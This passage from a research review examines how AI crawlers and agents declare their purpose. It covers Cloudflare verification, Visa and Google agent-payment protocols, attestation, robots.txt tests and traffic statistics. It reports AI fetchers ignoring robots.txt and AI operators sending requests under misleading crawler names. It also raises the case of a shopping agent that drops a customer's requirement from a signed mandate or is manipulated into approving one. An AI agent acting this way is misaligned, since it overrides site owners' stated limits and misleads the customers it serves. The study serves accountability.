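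An operator applies for Verified status through a form. The bot must identify itself by a method Cloudflare accepts, obey robots.txt, keep to reasonable request rates and have no record of evading site owners' preferences. A bot that reproduces pages in full cannot qualify. Until July, Cloudflare let Verified bots in by default. Now the status only makes a bot eligible, and the site's settings for that bot's behaviour class determine whether it gets in.

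Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's trusted status if its traffic doesn't match its disclosed purpose. It also reserves the right to reclassify a bot whose public documentation and observed behaviour differ from what the operator put on the form. Lee and Becker call the possible loss of status "a deterrent with teeth", because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. That figure comes from Cloudflare, which sells bot management.

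The deterrent works only against conduct that Cloudflare can detect. The company can measure how fast a crawler requests pages, which pages it takes and whether it respects robots.txt, but it can't see how the operator uses the pages after delivery. A search crawler could therefore keep its status even if its operator also trained AI models on those pages, unless evidence of the training came from somewhere other than the traffic.

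Each of these labels comes from a site, an operator or Cloudflare:

| Where the purpose appears | Who supplies it | What it expresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose field of the Signature Agent Card | Operator | Operator's claim | Individual draft |
| Signed intent header | Operator | Operator's claim about one visit | Possibility in the Web Bot Auth draft, with no format |
| AI-preferences vocabulary | Site owner or another declaring party | Wish | Working-group draft without consensus |
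| "use" in Content Signals | Site owner, or Cloudflare for its customers | Site's wish | In testing since July |
| "use" in the Forwarded header | Operator, sometimes through a platform | Operator's claim | Experiment |
| Behaviour class and Verified status | Cloudflare | Cloudflare's assessment | In use |

### Browsing and paying

A shop has better evidence of a visitor's purpose than a newspaper does, because a shopping agent's task ends in a transaction with the shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, builds on this by adapting Web Bot Auth so that an agent's signature marks each request as browsing or paying.

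Visa's protocol marks an agent's purpose in the signature's tag parameter, replacing web-bot-auth with agent-browser-auth when the agent is looking at products and agent-payer-auth when it is making a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay makes a similar distinction. An agent first has to register with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory.

In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe how Cloudflare checks these requests on a shop's behalf. Besides the usual checks on a signed request, Cloudflare checks that the nonce is new and that the tag has one of Visa's two values. Their sample browsing request has the general tag web-bot-auth, which the tag check as they describe it would reject.

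Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to the company's sample code, tells merchants that they can "Cryptographically Verify Agent Intent". A press summary, Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, defines this intent narrowly, as an indication that a trusted agent intends to get details about a specific product or to buy it. The agent supplies this indication itself. According to VentureBeat, it also sends data on whether the customer has an account with the shop and, optionally, payment details. The shop or its content delivery network then checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

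A shop can enforce the paying tag by refusing payment from any request that lacks it, but it has no comparable way to enforce the browsing tag, agent-browser-auth. An agent comparing two washing machines for a customer and an agent copying the whole price list for a competitor could both send that tag with a valid signature.

### One purchase, step by step

A shop that accepts an agent's payment also needs to know that the customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the payment companies and the credential provider, a digital wallet or similar service that holds the customer's payment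 details. A mandate is open if it sets limits for a future purchase, and closed if it refers to a specific checkout.

Suppose a reader of the recall article asks an agent to buy a new washing machine for at most $600, then leaves for work. Following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, with limits such as the type of product and the $600 maximum. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
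2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software rather than a language model, shows the limits to the customer. The customer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with the customer's key.
3. The agent finds a machine for $540. The shop creates a checkout with the item and the price, and signs it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the shop's signed text, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.
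5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, checks that the payment is within the limits, and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop compares the hash with its own checkout, checks each limit and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop then send signed receipts.

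If the shop can't resolve one of the limits, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the exact purchase. A customer who is present from the start sees the finished checkout and signs the closed mandates directly.

AP2 treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. The shop and the payment companies must therefore run their checks in deterministic code rather than with a language model, which someone could manipulate into approving a mandate. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the customer approved and what the shop offered.

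The evidence is weaker on whether the purchase was what the customer wanted. The agent writes the mandates after working out the customer's task, and AP2 doesn't cover how it works out the task. If the customer had also asked for a quiet machine and the agent left that out of the mandates, every signature would still verify if the agent bought a noisy one. To prevent this, the customer would have had to notice the omission in step 2. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2, makes the general point that the protocol enforces cryptographic correctness but doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

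In step 2, AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the customer's. The shop then relies on the provider's statement that the customer agreed.

De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, likewise conclude that payment mandates don't show that a signed cart matched the person's request. They work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants. They assessed 330 online shops and could determine an offer's full price from the published pages of only 18. A signed checkout would settle the price, but not every shop will provide one. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which links shops with agents' platforms, uses AP2 mandates only where both sides support them.

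The mandates also leave out most of what the agent does while shopping. If it looks at forty shops and buys from one, the other thirty-nine receive no mandate. The shop that makes the sale can't tell from the mandate whether the agent's operator kept a copy of the shop's catalogue.

### What a signature adds to a statement

A signature shows who made a statement but not whether the statement is true. If an operator signs the words "this visit is for search", the signature does not verify whether the page goes into a search index, a training set or both.

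Signing makes a false statement of purpose somewhat riskier for the operator. An operator can blame an unsigned request on an impostor, but it would struggle to disown a signed one unless it could show that someone had stolen its key or copied the request. A site could produce the signed statement in a dispute, and Cloudflare could cite it when withdrawing a bot's Verified status. A signature also lets a site connect many visits to the same operator, which makes patterns easier to find. However, no penalty can follow until someone discovers that the statement was false, and how likely that is depends on where the evidence can be found.

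### Which purposes a site can check

A service can check some declared purposes during the transaction. Buying is the clearest case, because the shop is a party to the sale and can compare the declared purpose with the agent's actions before shipping anything. Similarly, a newspaper can ask an agent that claims to act for a subscriber to log in to the subscriber's account. Neither check shows what else the operator may do with the information it collects.

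Sites can check other purposes by watching what an operator does over time. An operator that declares its program a user-triggered fetcher implies that people are asking for the pages. If the program works through ten years of a newspaper's archives in order, the newspaper has good reason to doubt this. A site can also compare a crawler's request rate and its compliance with robots.txt with the claims on its Signature Agent Card. It can look at what the operator publishes, too. An operator that promised use=reference has broken that promise if its answer engine reproduces whole articles, and a research project may eventually publish a paper that confirms why it collected the pages.

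A site can use an operator's conduct to expose a false purpose more easily than to confirm a true one. If the newspaper finds its recall article in an operator's search results, with a link, it knows that search was one purpose of the visit, but not whether it was the only one. Site owners often care about a declaration because of the uses it excludes. The newspaper admits a search crawler on the understanding that the operator won't train on the article. To confirm this, it would have to know everything the operator does with its copy for as long as it keeps one.

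Evidence of how an operator uses the pages it collects is visible only inside the operator's systems. This applies to training, to the promise in use=immediate to store nothing, and to any separation between pages collected for search and pages collected for training. Statistical tests can sometimes detect a text's influence on a trained model, but they reveal little about which visit supplied the text. An auditor with access to the operator's storage and training records could look for the evidence directly.

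### Remote attestation

Remote attestation might avoid the need to trust the operator, because it lets a distant party check which software a computer is running.

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the machine's operating system can't read or change. According to *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews standards for identifying agents, the region is also protected from the owner of the hardware. This matters because the owner may be the operator whose statement is in doubt. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads, known as a measurement, and uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement. The remote party verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength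 of this evidence depends on how well the environment works, how current the list of expected values is and how much one trusts the manufacturer.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, to prove that a safety filter, or guardrail, was running. A public program f runs in the protected environment on a public input x and, optionally, a secret input s, and produces the output r = f(x, s). The signed report contains the program's measurement m and a hash of the public input and output, d = Hash(x, r). Anyone who has x and r can recompute d and compare m with the measurement of the published program. If both match, that program produced that output from that input, and s remains private.

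The newspaper could ask for something similar from a search crawler. The operator would publish the crawler's source code, an auditor would confirm that it sends pages to a search index and nowhere else, and each visit would include a report from the processor. The newspaper could then check some of what only the operator could see before, including evidence of how the software handles the article. A signed statement of purpose can't provide that evidence.

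The newspaper would still depend on the auditor. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes attestation for services that relay requests to language models, states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement identifies good code only if it matches source code that someone has audited and that others can rebuild exactly.

The protection also ends when the article leaves the protected environment. A search service has to rank pages and show excerpts, so the operator would need to attest every program that receives the text, not just the crawler. Even then, the reports would describe only those machines, while a promise to use an article "only for search" covers the whole company. The operator might have another copy of the article from an earlier crawl or a data supplier, and could train on that.

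A browser agent's purpose may come from its user's instructions rather than its program. According to a draft on uses of attestation submitted to the IETF, an agent's model, tools and prompt template can change independently of the installed software, and usually change more often. The same attested program could compare washing machines for one user and copy a shop's catalogue for another. The operator could include the user's instructions in the attestation report, but the shop would then learn what its customer had asked for, perhaps including the most the customer would pay.

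Several published proposals would apply attestation to agents. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft from Huawei, defines standard claims about the integrity of a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the limits on what data the agent may access while running. The claim about training data comes closest to what the newspaper wants to know, but it describes a model rather than the purpose of a visit. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes signed records of what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result, tied to evidence from the hardware. These records might help an agent show that it had acted for a particular user.

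An earlier draft, Huang's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2025), covered agents' capabilities and the policies that constrain them, but expired in December 2025. The IETF attestation working group's page, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, also lists an April 2026 draft on attested identities for agents. No published proposal appears to apply remote attestation to web crawlers or to the purposes their operators declare.

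## Controlled tests of declared crawlers and agents

Researchers outside a company can't inspect what it does with the pages it collects, but they can build a website, choose its rules and log every visit. If they also cause the visit, for instance by asking a chatbot to open a page, they know why the program visited and can compare that with the name it sent. In other tests, researchers send out a client that identifies itself and record how websites respond.

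### Crawlers and robots.txt

Most tests of crawlers measure whether they obey robots.txt, which is only indirect evidence about their declared purpose. Ignoring the file is not in itself a misdeclaration, but many operators say publicly that their crawlers obey it, and researchers can check that claim with a test site.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how bots responded to different robots.txt rules. They used their university's web logs to follow 130 bots that identified themselves, and many that did not, over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all.

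Crawlers may comply better with mild rules partly because they can obey them by accident, for example when a rule closes a directory that the crawler would not have visited anyway. To obey a rule that closes the whole site, a crawler must stay away entirely. Better compliance with mild rules is therefore weak evidence that a crawler read them.

Impostors also complicate the figures, because researchers who don't detect a fake GPTBot will attribute its violations to OpenAI. Kim and colleagues looked for such cases. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), a later study of news sites, summarises their findings as moderate compliance by AI bots, with impersonation behind some of the violations.

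In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built two websites to test crawlers. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other site's file disallowed AI crawlers individually by name. Both sites contained ordinary text, images and links. The researchers linked to the sites from their own web pages so that crawlers would find them, then waited for visits from September 2024 to March 2025.

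Of the nine AI crawlers and fetchers that visited the site, seven obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, downloaded the file but did not follow it. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT for the page. The researchers confirmed that the visit came from an OpenAI IP address but could not explain it.

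In November 2024 they also ran an active test, in which they asked AI assistants to fetch pages from the two sites. The table combines both tests and uses the researchers' own classification of each program's purpose:

| Type of program | Obeyed robots.txt | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawlers | Amazonbot, Applebot, OAI-SearchBot | None |
| Training crawlers | CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider |
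| OpenAI's and Meta's own fetchers | Both, when the researchers asked for a page | ChatGPT-User, on its one unexplained visit |
| Other companies' fetchers, used by ChatGPT apps | 1 of 23 | 22 of 23, one of them because of a bug |

The three search crawlers did better here than the AI search crawlers in the university's logs. The two studies are hard to compare because three well-known crawlers are a small and probably favourable sample.

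Liu and colleagues guarded against impostors by comparing visitors' IP addresses with the operators' published lists. If an operator had no list, they searched for other people's reports of the same crawler from nearby addresses. ByteDance published no list at the time, so the finding against Bytespider depends on the second, weaker check.

Their list of AI names included 21 that belonged to real crawlers or fetchers, but 12 of those never visited during the six months, so the passive test provides no evidence about them. The test could also make an operator look more compliant than it was. If a company's declared crawler stayed away while another of its programs collected the same pages without identifying itself, the researchers would have recorded only the declared crawler's good behaviour. In 2025, Cloudflare accused the answer engine Perplexity of something similar after running its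 own test.

### Visits that the researchers caused

The study's most direct evidence about declared purpose came from the active test of Meta's AI assistant. According to Meta's documentation, the assistant should fetch pages under the name Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name in either test. When they asked the assistant for a page, the request arrived as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent. Meta used the same two names for collecting training data.

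The researchers knew the purpose of these visits because they had typed the requests themselves. Without that knowledge, a site owner who found Meta-ExternalAgent listed as a training crawler in a directory would have misread a visit made for a user as a training crawl. An owner also could not have used the crawler's name to block training while still serving users.

This isn't enough to show that Meta meant to mislead anyone. The test also doesn't show whether Meta trained on the pages its assistant fetched.

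In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues report a similar mismatch at Google. When they used the Deep Research feature of Google's chatbot Gemini, a bot called simply "Google" visited their test server. Google's documentation did not list that identifier, so site owners had no published purpose to look up.

ChatGPT apps, which other developers publish in ChatGPT's store, raise a different problem because they can retrieve web pages through the developers' own servers. Liu and colleagues started from a list of 5,000 leading apps, asked each one to fetch a page, and traced the resulting visits to 23 fetchers. Twenty of them never requested robots.txt. Although the user stays inside a ChatGPT conversation, the site gets a request from a company that OpenAI's documentation of its own four programs doesn't cover.

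Evidence conflicts on whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt. In November 2024, it requested robots.txt from Liu and colleagues' sites and stopped when the file disallowed it. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues used a robots.txt file that allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, then told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. Their server logged a request for robots.txt and, within the same second, a request for the disallowed page. OpenAI's documentation at the time said that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt.

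Both results may be right. The tests took place four months apart, and OpenAI could have changed its software in between. The rules also differed, since one pair of sites was entirely closed and the other site had a single closed directory. The March visit is unlikely to have come from an impostor, because it followed the researchers' own instruction. But the log they published covers only one visit, which is enough to disprove a claim that ChatGPT-User always obeys robots.txt but far too little to estimate how often it doesn't. OpenAI removed its commitment in December 2025, so the same fetch today would not contradict its documentation.

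Cui and colleagues also tried to detect visits to sites they did not control. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices or rankings on each of five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes. It answered between 36% and 60% correctly, depending on the site, and they concluded that ChatGPT-User had read the disallowed pages. Correct answers are weaker evidence than a server log, because music charts and film scores appear on many other sites where ChatGPT could have found them.

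All of these visits took place before the summer of 2025, so they don't cover newer programs such as Google-Agent. Liu and colleagues also measured how websites treat visitors that give an AI company's name, and studies from 2026 have followed up on that part of their work.

### How sites treat clients that identify themselves

Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024 with an automated browser, first with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string and then with the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, keeping everything else the same. At 1,433 sites (14%), the response changed in a way that indicated blocking. Another 1,487 sites blocked the automated browser even under the ordinary string, so they gave no result.

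Only 35 of the 1,433 sites also had rules for these two crawlers in robots.txt. The crawlers' operator could have read the other sites' files and still not known that its crawlers were unwelcome.

News sites are more consistent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of the reputable news sites they studied and 9.8% of the misinformation sites refused both Anthropic names. Nearly half of those reputable sites also disallowed the crawlers in robots.txt, compared with fewer than 2% of the misinformation sites.

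Shops and travel companies have different reasons to admit or refuse an agent, since it may be bringing them a customer. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, who are researchers at a company, included an access census in their pilot assessment of merchants. On 30 September 2026, they requested the home pages of 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. They used a simple HTTP program and a headless browser, which is a real browser running without a visible window. Both gave the probe's name and a link to the company, and they didn't hide that they were automated or try to get past barriers.

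Each client could read about three quarters of the home pages, but neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The proportion of sites that neither client could read was 8.0% among sports and venue sites, 29.2% among retail sites and 42.9% among travel sites, although the travel figure comes from only 35 sites.

At 76 sites (13.7%), both clients met a challenge, a block page or an error. The rest of the 105 "unreadable" sites include some that did not respond, returned an almost empty page to one of the clients, or disallowed the visit in robots.txt. At 63 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt itself, so crawlers could not read the rules they were expected to follow.

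In the census, the HTTP program declared its purpose with the words "research probe" in its user-agent string, and the headless browser did not. Sites challenged or refused the HTTP program 87 times and the headless browser 108 times. This difference can't be attributed to the wording, because the two clients also ran different software and many sites react to that.

The census also can't show that sites refused these clients because they had identified themselves, since the researchers deliberately sent no undeclared request for comparison. A site may have been blocking all automated visitors, or all visitors from the Ontario network the researchers used. In another part of the pilot, three merchants that had refused both declared clients let in an AI assistant working in a person's own browser, but that browser also differed from the declared clients in more than how it identified itself.

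For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from 10,000 popular sites under 16 identities, including ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and ordinary Chrome. They made all the requests for each page within a minute or two. They requested it as Chrome first, last and at a random point in between, and under the other identities in random order. In the main comparison, only the user-agent string differed.

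The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests had succeeded, which excluded sites that were down or that blocked their network. The repeated requests also showed how much a page changes by itself as headlines and advertisements rotate. Correcting for these changes reduced the share of sites flagged by chance from 7.2% to below 1%, and the method still found 97% of the differences that the researchers had planted to test it.

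ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome at 74% of the sites, an altered page at 5% and a refusal at 21%. The name alone made a large difference to the refusal rate, which ranged from 18% to 28% for the AI names but was 5.7% for an unfamiliar research bot and 0.5% under the name Firefox. Of the refusals of user-triggered fetchers, 88% did not appear in the sites' robots.txt files, which agrees with the earlier finding about Anthropic's crawlers.

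The researchers were impersonating OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so a site that checked the IP address would have been right to refuse them. To see how sites treat a genuine fetcher, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude fetcher request 326 pages from an IP address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that had been blocked for their imitation.

Many sites, or the companies that filter traffic for them, therefore check who is behind a name, but none of the checks in these tests concerned purpose. The checks favour operators that those companies already recognise. A small operator that gives its real name but has no recognised address may be refused just as an impostor would be, which gives it a reason not to identify itself.

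### Telling browser agents from people

If a browser agent sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string, a site has to recognise the agent another way. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite *FP-Agent* as finding that browser agents can be distinguished by their behaviour. They also cite research showing that the puzzles and automatic checks meant to keep programs out, known as challenges, do not reliably stop these agents. Passing a challenge is therefore poor evidence that a visitor is a person.

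Technical traits of a visitor's connection and browser can also identify an agent. Between January and May 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues had six AI web agents visit their test sites (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). The researchers could distinguish all six from human visitors and from one another without watching how the agents behaved over several visits.

This is encouraging for sites that want to find undeclared automation, but finding it is harder on a public website. Fayolle and colleagues used their own computers to represent legitimate visitors. A newspaper's readers use a much wider range of devices and settings, some unusual enough to look automated, so a method that made no mistakes on test sites could still block real readers. A site would also have to update its methods as agents' software changes.

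Even a correct identification tells the site only which software is visiting. The user's instructions, and so the purpose of the visit, remain unknown.

### What a server log leaves out

None of these tests records what an operator does with a page after receiving it. Suppose the newspaper with the recall article ran the robots.txt test on its own site, allowing OAI-SearchBot and disallowing GPTBot, and after six months its log showed regular visits from OAI-SearchBot and none from GPTBot. The log would look the same whether or not the operator also trained a model on the pages OAI-SearchBot fetched, and running the test longer would not change that.

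Even if GPTBot did not appear in the log, the newspaper's text could still have been used to train an AI model. Liu and colleagues note that some AI companies get training text from other organisations' crawls. If that text came from Common Crawl, the newspaper's log would show only a visit from its crawler, CCBot.

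## Measurements of traffic and of published policies

Controlled tests follow a few visits closely, while content delivery networks record far more. One such network, Cloudflare, is the source of the most widely quoted figures on why AI companies crawl the web. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could sort by purpose in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-purpose crawlers made more than 36% of the requests. The exact values appeared only in a chart, but *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, gives them as 51.8% for training, 36.6% for mixed use and 8.6% for search.

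Those percentages are already out of date. Cloudflare publishes a similar breakdown through Radar, its public data service, and *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) uses the October figures, downloaded on 10 November. Training had fallen to 43.6% of AI-bot requests, and search had risen to 11.6%. Requests with mixed purposes made up 39.3%, and fetches for users made up 3.9%. The remaining 1.5% came from bots whose operators had published no purpose.

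The mixed category consists largely of Googlebot, which sent 23.7% of all AI-bot requests in October. Google uses what it collects for both search and AI. Mixed-purpose crawlers make up a larger share of AI crawler requests on news and media sites than on the average site, reaching 47.7% between July and September. For nearly half of these visits, a newspaper could not learn from even an honest label whether the operator wanted its article for search, training or both.

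### The same traffic under new labels

Radar's figures for past months also change after publication. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data about websites, compares three readings of the same 28 days, ending on 22 June 2026:

| When TechnologyChecker read the data | Training | Mixed purpose | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 52.3% | 34.2% | 10.1% |
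| 1 August | 45.9% | 40.5% | 10.1% |
| 1 October | 51.2% | 40.5% | 4.9% |

The visits had already happened, so TechnologyChecker concludes that Cloudflare changed the labels. Cloudflare first moved some requests from training to mixed purpose, then others from search to training. The second change cut the search share for August 2026 from 16.5% to 8.4%. Anyone who quotes one of these shares therefore needs to give both the date of the reading and the month it covers.

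Most of the apparent fall in training's share of AI crawling, from nearly 80% in July 2025 to 22% that spring, comes from adding Googlebot and similar crawlers to the total. The 80% figure is from Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025), which had no category for mixed purposes. Under the labels Cloudflare was using a year later, training made up 28.7% of requests in the second quarter of 2025 and mixed purposes 65.1%. Without the mixed requests, training's share is 82%.

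Weiss and colleagues also describe pure search crawling as a "small and declining share" of activity. The share was small, but Radar's quarterly figures don't show a decline. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, search's share rose from 4.6% to 9.1% under the July 2026 labels, and from 0.8% to 4.1% under the October labels.

### Where a label comes from

Radar assigns a purpose to each request based on the crawler's name, without observing what the request is for. According to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025), Radar searches the user-agent strings of requests for the names of known AI crawlers, using a public list that volunteers maintain. Cloudflare takes each crawler's purpose from its operator or, failing that, from other industry sources. For example, GPTBot's requests count as training because OpenAI's documentation describes GPTBot as a training crawler.

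Because these statistics rely on operators' own declarations, nobody can use them to estimate how many operators lie. If an operator declared that its crawler was for search, fetched a million pages and used them all for training, Radar would add a million requests to the search column. If every operator lied in this way, the chart would look the same as if they all told the truth.

Labels from third parties avoid this problem but rest on weaker evidence. According to Mehri and colleagues, ByteDance publishes no documentation for Bytespider, yet the breakdown counts it as a training crawler. In 2025, Cloudflare said Meta "likely" used Meta-ExternalAgent to collect training data. When Liu and colleagues asked Meta's assistant to open a page, the request sometimes arrived under that name, so Radar would have counted a fetch for a user as training.

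The circularity also affects how trends can be interpreted. The share of OpenAI's AI-bot requests sent by its search crawler and user-triggered fetcher rose from 23% in February 2026 to 51% by October. Elbeyoglu concludes that OpenAI's crawling has shifted from collecting training data to answering questions, which is plausible because people use ChatGPT for search. But where a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, so OAI-SearchBot could now be fetching some pages that GPTBot would once have fetched for training. The share of requests attributed to training would then fall without any change in what OpenAI trains on.

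Radar's "undeclared" category, at 1.5%, covers bots that give a name but have no published purpose. It does not measure undeclared automation, because a program that sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string has no crawler name for Radar to match.

Cloudflare classed 60.7% of all requests in October 2026 as human and 39.3% as automated. For June, Chowdhury cites a Cloudflare figure of 57.5% automated, which counts only requests for web pages and leaves out images, scripts and other files. Both figures depend on Cloudflare recognising automation. If it fails to recognise a browser agent on someone's laptop, it counts the agent's requests as human, and nobody can work out from the totals how often this happens. Weiss and colleagues call the automated majority "agent traffic", but the figure includes every kind of bot, most of which have nothing to do with AI agents.

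### The growth of user-triggered fetching

AI crawling triggered by user requests grew faster than any other kind in 2025. Cloudflare's annual review of internet traffic (2025) gives the growth as "over 15x" in a heading and as more than 21 times, from January to early December, in the text below it, and doesn't explain the difference. Most of the growth tracked that of ChatGPT-User traffic, which peaked at 16 times its level at the start of the year.

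At its peak in 2025, training traffic was 32 times as large as user-triggered traffic. The user-triggered share of AI crawler requests roughly doubled from 1.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026. The monthly share has fluctuated, with 4.8% in August, 3.1% in September and 3.9% in October.

These figures probably understate how often AI systems open pages for people, because they include only fetchers with a recognised name of their own. They omit browser agents that look like Chrome and assistants whose requests arrive under a training crawler's name.

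### How often a name is false

Impersonation is easier to measure than a false declaration of purpose, because a site can compare the name given in a request with the network address it came from. Published rates of impersonation still differ widely, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a failed check.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors in their university's web logs. They had noticed that most bots send nearly all their traffic from a single network, so if at least 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests under the same name from other networks as possible fakes. By this test, 33 of 9,103 requests (0.4%) under the name Googlebot were suspect, as were 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) under the name Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Most of the other bots they flagged had fewer than five suspect requests per other network.

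The method can overcount or undercount fakes. ClaudeBot appeared mostly from Amazon's cloud and sometimes from Google's, which could mean an impostor or a company that rents from both. Kim and colleagues also suspect that their university's filters had already removed many fakes by checking addresses. The 0.4% was measured after that filtering, so other sites may well receive more fakes.

A newer study shows how much the results depend on the choice of check. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) analysed traffic to their company's video-summary site, glasp.co. They recorded whether Cloudflare had marked each request as coming from a verified bot, and whether the request came from a network listed for that bot. The percentages below are shares of the requests made under each bot's name. The company withholds the underlying counts.

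| Name in the request | Not verified by Cloudflare | Not verified, and from outside the listed networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

Half of the ChatGPT-User requests were not verified, yet almost all of them came from networks where one would expect to find the real fetcher. Verification seems to have missed many genuine requests, though other customers of a shared cloud could have sent some of the unverified ones. A site owner who treated every unverified request as fake would therefore probably mistake many genuine requests for impostors.

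The Perplexity-User row is harder to interpret because nearly every request failed both checks, which could mean widespread impersonation or a real fetcher running on unlisted machines. The training crawlers have low failure rates on both measures. This suggests that few impostors used the names GPTBot and ClaudeBot on this site, but a site with more valuable content might attract more of them.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that 5.7% of requests using the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers and scrapers were fake. This is higher than most of the rates in the stricter column above, but it pools all 16 names, and a few that are often impersonated could account for most of the fake requests. Its customers may also be unusual, since companies often buy bot detection because they have a problem with bots.

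Impostors could also distort the purpose statistics, although sources disagree on how much. TechnologyChecker says Radar's breakdown covers verified crawlers. Elbeyoglu writes that Radar identifies AI bots by user-agent string, so impostors may be among them, and Cloudflare's 2025 account of its method supports this reading.

In October 2026, 91.7% of AI-bot requests to Turkish sites used Googlebot's name, and those sites refused 58.3% of all AI-bot requests with a 403 error. Elbeyoglu suggests that either firewalls were stopping a large number of fake Googlebots or a few big sites were turning the real one away. Radar's totals are consistent with either explanation.

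### What sites ask for in robots.txt

Audits of robots.txt files record site owners' preferences before any crawler arrives. They also show what an operator might gain by mislabeling a crawler. If sites treated search and training crawlers alike, an operator would have little reason to pass one off as the other.

Popular sites treat training and search crawlers differently. On 9 November 2026, Radar scanned 4,409 robots.txt files from leading domains. Of these, 549 (12.5%) disallowed GPTBot across the whole site, while 194 (4.4%) did so for PerplexityBot, a search crawler, and only 15 (0.3%) for Googlebot. An operator that obeys robots.txt can therefore reach more sites with a search label than with a training label. The gap has probably widened, since a similar scan of 3,816 files in June 2025 found 250 (6.6%) that disallowed GPTBot across the whole site. Many owners also explicitly allow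 GPTBot. In November, 360 files gave it permission for at least part of the site, more than for any other crawler in Elbeyoglu's list.

Young software companies rarely block AI training crawlers or AI search crawlers. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 companies from the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator and got a usable result for 569 sites in October 2026. Eighteen sites (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, and three (0.5%) blocked an AI search crawler. Fifteen of the 18 left AI search fully open, the choice that separate crawler names are meant to allow. At 467 of the 569 sites (82%), the robots.txt file named no AI crawler or did not exist. These companies want people to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing and documentation, so the result can't be extended to publishers.

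News sites are far stricter. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. The reputable sites distinguish less between purposes than the start-ups do. More than half disallowed GPTBot, and between 40% and 50% also disallowed the user-triggered ChatGPT-User. An operator would gain little on those sites by falsely claiming to act for a user.

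### Where files and traffic disagree

The files record requests, and Radar records how servers actually respond. Elbeyoglu's October figures make it possible to compare the two for five programs:

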